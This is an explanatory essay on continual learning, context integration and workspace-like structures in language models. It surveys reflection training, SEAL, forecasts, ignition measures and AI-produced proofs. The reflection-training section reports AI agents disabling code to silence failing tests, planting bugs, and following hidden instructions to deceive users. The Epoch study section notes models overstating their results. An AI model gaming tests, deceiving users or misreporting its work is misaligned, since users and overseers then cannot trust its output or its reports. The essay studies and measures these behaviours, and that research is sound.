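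SEAL comes closer than written notes to giving a model lasting memory, but the model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined as it learned new ones, though it didn't collapse. The method is also slow, since testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round used 50 passages with five self-edits each, which would take two to three hours if the software tested them one at a time. The outer loop also needs questions with known answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these itself, but its misreadings of a passage could then affect both the training data and the test.

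*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL has the model fill in a fixed template. The paper defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure a system uses to change itself to do better at a task. Such a procedure could collect new data or rewrite the software around the model. The study covers only training data and settings, because the full range of possible procedures is too large to explore easily.

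### Training on reflections that the model never writes in use

While SEAL changes what a model knows, counterfactual reflection training uses text written by the model to change what it considers while working. Gurnee and colleagues describe this method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It follows from their finding that Claude reasons partly through its J-space. If Claude thinks with what it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it thinks without interruption.

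They tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5 as follows:

1. They had Claude start 10,000 tasks from its normal training environments and cut each one off at a random point. In some cases it had already done something wrong, such as disabling part of a program to silence a failing test.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They gave Claude 20 principles from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for it, and had it write two to four paragraphs applying the relevant ones to the task.
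4. They deleted the principles and trained Claude to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone. The training didn't reward or correct the work that came before the question.

Claude was then tested on two benchmarks. It was not asked to reflect in either, and it wrote no reflections. The first placed Claude in the middle of 27 long tasks in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one itself. Claude then had to summarise its progress. The second consisted of 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating a legal risk to win a larger fee. Another model graded the responses from 0 (honest) to 1 (fully deceptive).

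After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in Claude's J-space as it read the test prompts. To find out whether these concepts caused the improvement, the researchers removed them and reran the tests.

| Version of Claude | Planted bugs | Deceptive role-plays |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Before training, concepts removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
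| After training, concepts removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the planted bugs, removing the concepts undid almost all of the improvement and had no effect on the original model. The role-play results are less clear, because removal raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 but also made the original model more deceptive. With the concepts removed from both models, the trained model was still better by 0.25 points, down from 0.33. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the rest of the effect depends on concepts missing from their list or on changes that the J-lens doesn't detect.

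The planted-bug result is strong evidence that training on a model's own text can change what enters its shared state in situations where it never produces that text. Anthropic supplied the principles, so the process wasn't self-contained. Claude probably already knew how to write an honest summary, so the training only had to make it apply that skill. Gurnee and colleagues don't yet know how widely the method works, or whether it can instil anything more specific than a general attention to ethics.

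An outside test shows how training a model on its own output can go wrong. *Inoculate or Reflect* started with a Qwen3-8B model that agreed with users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems 52% of the time, and trained it on reflections about those exchanges. The model then agreed with only 1.8% of wrong answers, but it also disputed 54% of correct ones, compared with 13% before any fine-tuning. It had apparently learned to disagree more readily without learning to check the arithmetic. The test covered one model, one training run and one kind of problem.

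Both experiments measured conduct, but the same method could test context integration. Researchers could interrupt a model during a long task, ask which earlier facts bear on the next step, and train it on the answers a verifier approved. If the model then used earlier facts better when nobody interrupted it, training on its own output would have improved how well it integrates context.

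## How capable a system must be

Training a model on its own output might gradually improve its use of context. Some people doubt that such improvements could ever give a system like today's an integrated context. Some of them think models must be much larger and train for much longer. Others think AI needs a new paradigm, meaning a design or way of learning as different from current ones as the transformer was from its predecessors.

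The leading labs are betting on scale, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. They train models on huge numbers of tasks with checkable answers and expect general skills to result, such as making progress on an open-ended problem for weeks. On this view, a model needn't change its weights in use, because a large enough context window could hold the six months of experience that a new employee is often said to need to become productive. But context windows have stayed at around a million tokens for about two years, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee points out in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*.

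Lee thinks AI researchers may need to rethink the transformer. He pasted part of an unpublished essay he had written in 2012 into ChatGPT, which named him as the author after nine paragraphs but couldn't point to anything in the text that identified him. It had learned his style in training, as knowledge it couldn't put into words. Lee argues that a model with frozen weights has no reliable way to build up such knowledge from what it encounters in use, and that this limitation would hold back an AI scientist. A system could combine everything in its context window perfectly and still not answer his objection, which concerns lasting memory.

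### Learning a new subject with frozen weights

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues more precisely that a model can't learn by imitation how to keep learning. Pretraining is a form of imitation, because it teaches a model to reproduce what people wrote. Suppose a network learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, changing its weights over a million rounds, and a transformer is then trained to imitate the record of its play. To match the network's progress, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those weight changes using only its activations, which Byrnes considers impossible. He doesn't think reinforcement learning can supply this ability either, since the model still ends up with frozen weights.

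Byrnes imagines developers removing everything related to linear algebra from a model's training data, then putting textbooks on the subject in its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Nobody can understand eigenvectors (directions that a matrix stretches without turning) before understanding matrices and how to multiply them. In a transformer, each such step has to happen in a higher layer than the one before, and the model may run out of layers. He argues that writing notes wouldn't help, because the model would have to make sense of them in the next forward pass with the same weights. A human student might need months, but her brain changes as she reads, so a sentence that baffled her at first eventually becomes clear.

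One reader replied that writing removes the limit on depth, as it does in a chain of thought. If the upper layers computed something about matrices, the model could write an explanation that its lower layers would process quickly. The key-value cache would keep the result, and the model could use the new concept at later tokens much as it uses concepts stored in its weights. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write explanations that suit its lower layers. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain explanations, and that no text could teach a model eigenvectors from scratch in a single pass.

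The theorems about written reasoning don't settle this, because they show that a transformer can carry out any efficient procedure by writing out the steps, and Byrnes grants that a model could follow a procedure without understanding it. But he overstates the case when he describes each pass as looking at the text "with fresh eyes", since the cache keeps the model's earlier work on the textbook. Still, a new concept can reach the lower layers only as text, so the dispute is over how far text can compress the concept. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes described it, but the reader who disagreed with him accepted that current models would fail it.

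Readers also pointed to transformers that had learned from records of other systems' learning and then adapted to new tasks. Byrnes objected that such a model may only have copied a good strategy. To test this, he proposed ending the training records before the original systems had finished improving. A transformer that had learned how to learn should then improve beyond anything in the records.

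A developer could avoid the problem by letting the weights change in use. But new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. The brain seems to avoid this by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus, in patterns with little overlap, while the cortex changes slowly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, considers continual learning a major obstacle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

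Notes had not provided one by November. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (Foma, 2026) describes Continual-ARC, a test in which small grid puzzles return after a gap with new inputs. Wrong answers and demonstrations add to an agent's cost, so useful memories should lower it. Three agent systems running on GPT-6 Luna saved almost nothing with the notes they chose to keep. One of them loaded its notes on nearly every return, but they contained only general advice. When told to keep one working program per puzzle, the systems saved 17% to 62% of the cost that learning could avoid. The models could evidently use a good record but didn't choose to make one. A stored program also works without any new understanding, so the result doesn't answer Byrnes.

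### How long a new paradigm might take

Even if Byrnes is right, the missing ability could arrive soon. Scott Alexander argues this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. One way to make the rule exact is to put the chance that it lasts at least another t years at

T / (T + t)

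The transformer dates from 2017, so T is nine. The rule gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three, since the chance of no such advance in three years is 9 / (9 + 3) = 0.75. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, T is 16 and the chance reaches 25% after about five years. People who expect language models to be enough give similar dates for AGI.

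Alexander adds that a new paradigm would spread faster than the last one did. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power. He also expects labs to stay with language models as long as scaling works. If it stopped working, they would try alternatives they already know about and then resume scaling.

Alexander's estimate depends heavily on which past advance the missing one resembles. If continual learning requires something as basic as the multilayer perceptron, which he dates to 1967, then T is 59 and the 25% point is about 20 years away. The rule also predicts when some advance of a given size will arrive, which might not be the one that lets models keep learning. But Alexander does show that even if AI needs a new paradigm, AGI isn't necessarily far away.

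Cost may also be a reason for the delay. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that each company would need its own copy of a model that learned on the job, and would have to start again with each new version the developer released. If cost is the main obstacle, labs may have made little progress because they had little reason to try.

### Signs of a workspace in smaller models

If only very capable systems could integrate context, small ones should show no trace of it. Yet He and Wu's tiny AFGW combined facts from separate modules. They had designed and trained it to do so, which leaves open what happens in ordinary models. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, looked for one feature of a workspace, ignition, in 12 open models with 70 million to 9.2 billion parameters:

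1. Rahbar gave each model sentences with some of the words masked.
2. At every layer, a simple classifier tried to read a fact about the sentence from the model's state, such as whether it was grammatical.
3. Software fitted an S-shaped curve to the classifier's accuracy across the layers. With a and b as the lowest and highest accuracy, and ℓ₀ as the midpoint, accuracy at layer ℓ is

a + (b − a) / (1 + e^(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

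The score, β, is high if the fact becomes readable suddenly and low if it emerges gradually. It averaged 113.1 with the true labels and 11.8 when Rahbar shuffled them, so it reflects something real in the sentences. But it doesn't rise steadily with model size.

| Family | Scores, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 60.5 (70 million parameters), 173.1 (410 million), 175.7 (1.4 billion), 157.9 (6.9 billion) |
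| GPT-2 | 104.7 (124 million), 147.9 (355 million), 135.3 (1.5 billion) |
| Gemma 2 | 204.0 (2.6 billion), 183.6 (9.2 billion) |
| Mamba | 111.5 (1.4 billion), 78.9 (2.8 billion) |

The largest model never has the highest score in its family. But the margins of error are wide, and the only clear difference is the rise between the two smallest Pythia models. Rahbar didn't test whether the score predicts any ability. Since larger models in a family are usually more capable, the pattern gives no reason to think the score predicts ability.

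It is also doubtful that the score measures ignition. In the brain, ignition is a sudden response to a slightly stronger stimulus, while Rahbar measures a sudden change from one layer to the next. When Rahbar strengthened the signal by masking fewer words, the score did not consistently rise. By the paper's formula, the main part of the transition takes 4.39/β layers, where β is the score. A score of 100 would therefore mean a transition of about a twenty-third of a layer, which is too short to measure with classifiers that read the state only once per layer. A classifier can also find information that the model never uses.

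Models with attention averaged 130.0 across all the individual fits, compared with 68.7 for the Mamba models. This is consistent with the idea that attention broadcasts information, although the smaller Mamba model scored higher than the smallest GPT-2. Huginn's transition was about twice as steep across its loops as across its depth. Wang and Reid found no sharp switch in Huginn with their own test of ignition, so two measures can evidently give different results for the same model.

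Rahbar also looked for when ignition appears during training, using 19 saved versions of two Pythia models. In the 410-million-parameter model, the average score rose from 39.6 to 66.0 at step 256 of 143,000, well before such models develop induction heads at around step 2,000. Induction heads let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had no clear turning point, and its score fell to nearly zero after step 4,000, yet its finished version scores 175.7 in the main results. The training analysis used far fewer sentences, so noise could explain the mismatch, but the measure is too unstable to establish when a workspace appears. Claude's J-space exists by the end of pretraining, which gives only an upper limit on when it formed.

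### Two proofs from late 2026

The most capable systems offer a different kind of evidence, because some of what they do would be very hard without integrating context. In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can focus, as light does through a lens, and the conjecture is that very strong focusing lasts only briefly, so the waves are usually much less concentrated than in the worst case.

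Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. ITHome's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026) reports that the model proved it in every dimension, and that the key step was a new auxiliary differential equation. The result also settles two other problems in all dimensions. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn around. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* notes that this conjecture had been known only up to three dimensions. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a version in the proof checker Lean the next day.

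In November, models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of calculation that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains it with a grid of four numbers, a and b above c and d. Its determinant is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For a 13 × 13 grid, each is a sum of more than six billion products. A shortcut known long before computers finds the determinant with fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Any method using only additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than every polynomial in the size of the grid.

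RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that Anthropic published its proof about six hours before OpenAI and that the two proofs take different approaches. Both have Lean versions, and Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written checkers have confirmed Anthropic's.

Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long. In an argument of that length, a definition has to suit every later step that relies on it, and a change in one place can break another. A system probably couldn't produce an argument that long without bringing together much of what it knows and has already written. The proofs also weaken one of Byrnes's supporting points, that models don't invent useful new concepts. The October proof relied on a new equation, and according to Root.cz, several of the November results share a new framework based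 on the geometry of tensors (grids of numbers with any number of dimensions). A model might still have built these from concepts it learned in training, and solving a problem this way doesn't add the new idea to its weights.

However, published proofs are a selected sample. When OpenAI released solutions to ten other open problems earlier in the year, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The date of a result also may not show when models became able to produce it, because the ability can exist before anyone asks for it. Two older models turned out to be able to prove one of the ten results from an ordinary chat window.

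Claude has also shown that it can keep a very large project consistent. In September, it finished a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days of largely independent work, and NDTV reports that the project runs to 13 million lines. That is far more than a million-token window can hold, so Claude must have relied on stored files. But a formal proof suits this way of working, because it divides into small statements that Lean can check one at a time.

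### Where leading models fall short

The same generation of models does much worse at inventing research methods. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it had asked models to devise a way of training AI as good as one that people had recently found. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Neither had seen the human method, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

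In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents handled all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

OpenAI's figures for work by its own staff are more favourable. In November, the company estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that agents had finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

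A lack of context integration might explain some of these failures, since choosing a promising experiment requires weighing earlier results, costs and half-formed ideas together. But a lack of useful practice could also explain them, because nobody can score a research direction as quickly and reliably as Lean checks a proof. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

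Patel thinks that a task must be both easy to check and "grindable", which means that many copies of a model can attempt it at once under identical conditions. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from an online shop, but the shop will block a thousand agents that try the same purchase. Developers can build imitation shops, but that takes a lot of work. Patel offers this as one reason models have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming.

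Models should fail most on tasks that combine the most information if poor integration is their main limit, and on tasks where nobody can give them many scored attempts if the main limit is lack of practice. The 70-page proofs favour the second explanation, because they combine a lot of information but are easy to check. The two explanations are still hard to separate, because open-ended work also tends to last longer and depend more on experience, so it relies more on lasting memory.

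### Forecasts and what they rest on

The results in mathematics changed Patel's mind about when superintelligence will arrive. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The change is notable because Patel had called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", according to Transformer.

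The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, also from November, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Kapoor and colleagues expect abilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. Each of these forecasts is about results and is compatible with more than one view of the architecture. For example, AI could match the best researchers by 2028 because scaling was enough, or because a lab found a new way for models to learn.

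### Why these results don't isolate architecture

Nobody outside the labs knows exactly what produced the November proofs, which both came from unreleased models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports similar secrecy earlier, when an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The company didn't disclose how the model's architecture differed from that of earlier models, what data it had used or what each problem cost. There were hints that the system was several agents working together. If a leading system contains a loop, a workspace or some way of updating its weights, its success doesn't show that an ordinary transformer is enough.

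Even with full disclosure, it would be hard to tell what caused any improvement in how systems integrate context, because developers changed several things at once. Compared with models from two years earlier, leading systems have had more reinforcement learning, write much longer chains of thought, use more tools and often work in teams. A failure doesn't prove the architecture is at fault either, because the same model might succeed with different training, as small models did on two-hop questions once researchers changed their training data.

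Running Byrnes's thought experiment could separate some of these causes. Researchers could remove a subject from the training data of a mid-sized model, then give copies of the model the same textbooks, practice problems and amount of computation. One copy could only read and answer, another could also write notes and reread them, and a third could update its weights as it studied. A fourth model, trained separately with the same data and computation, could have a loop that feeds its upper layers back into its lower ones. If the copy with notes kept up with the copy that updated its weights, Byrnes would be wrong about frozen models. If only the looped model kept up, the limit on depth would matter more than the frozen weights. Repeating the test at several sizes would show whether the differences shrink as models grow, as the labs that favor scaling expect.
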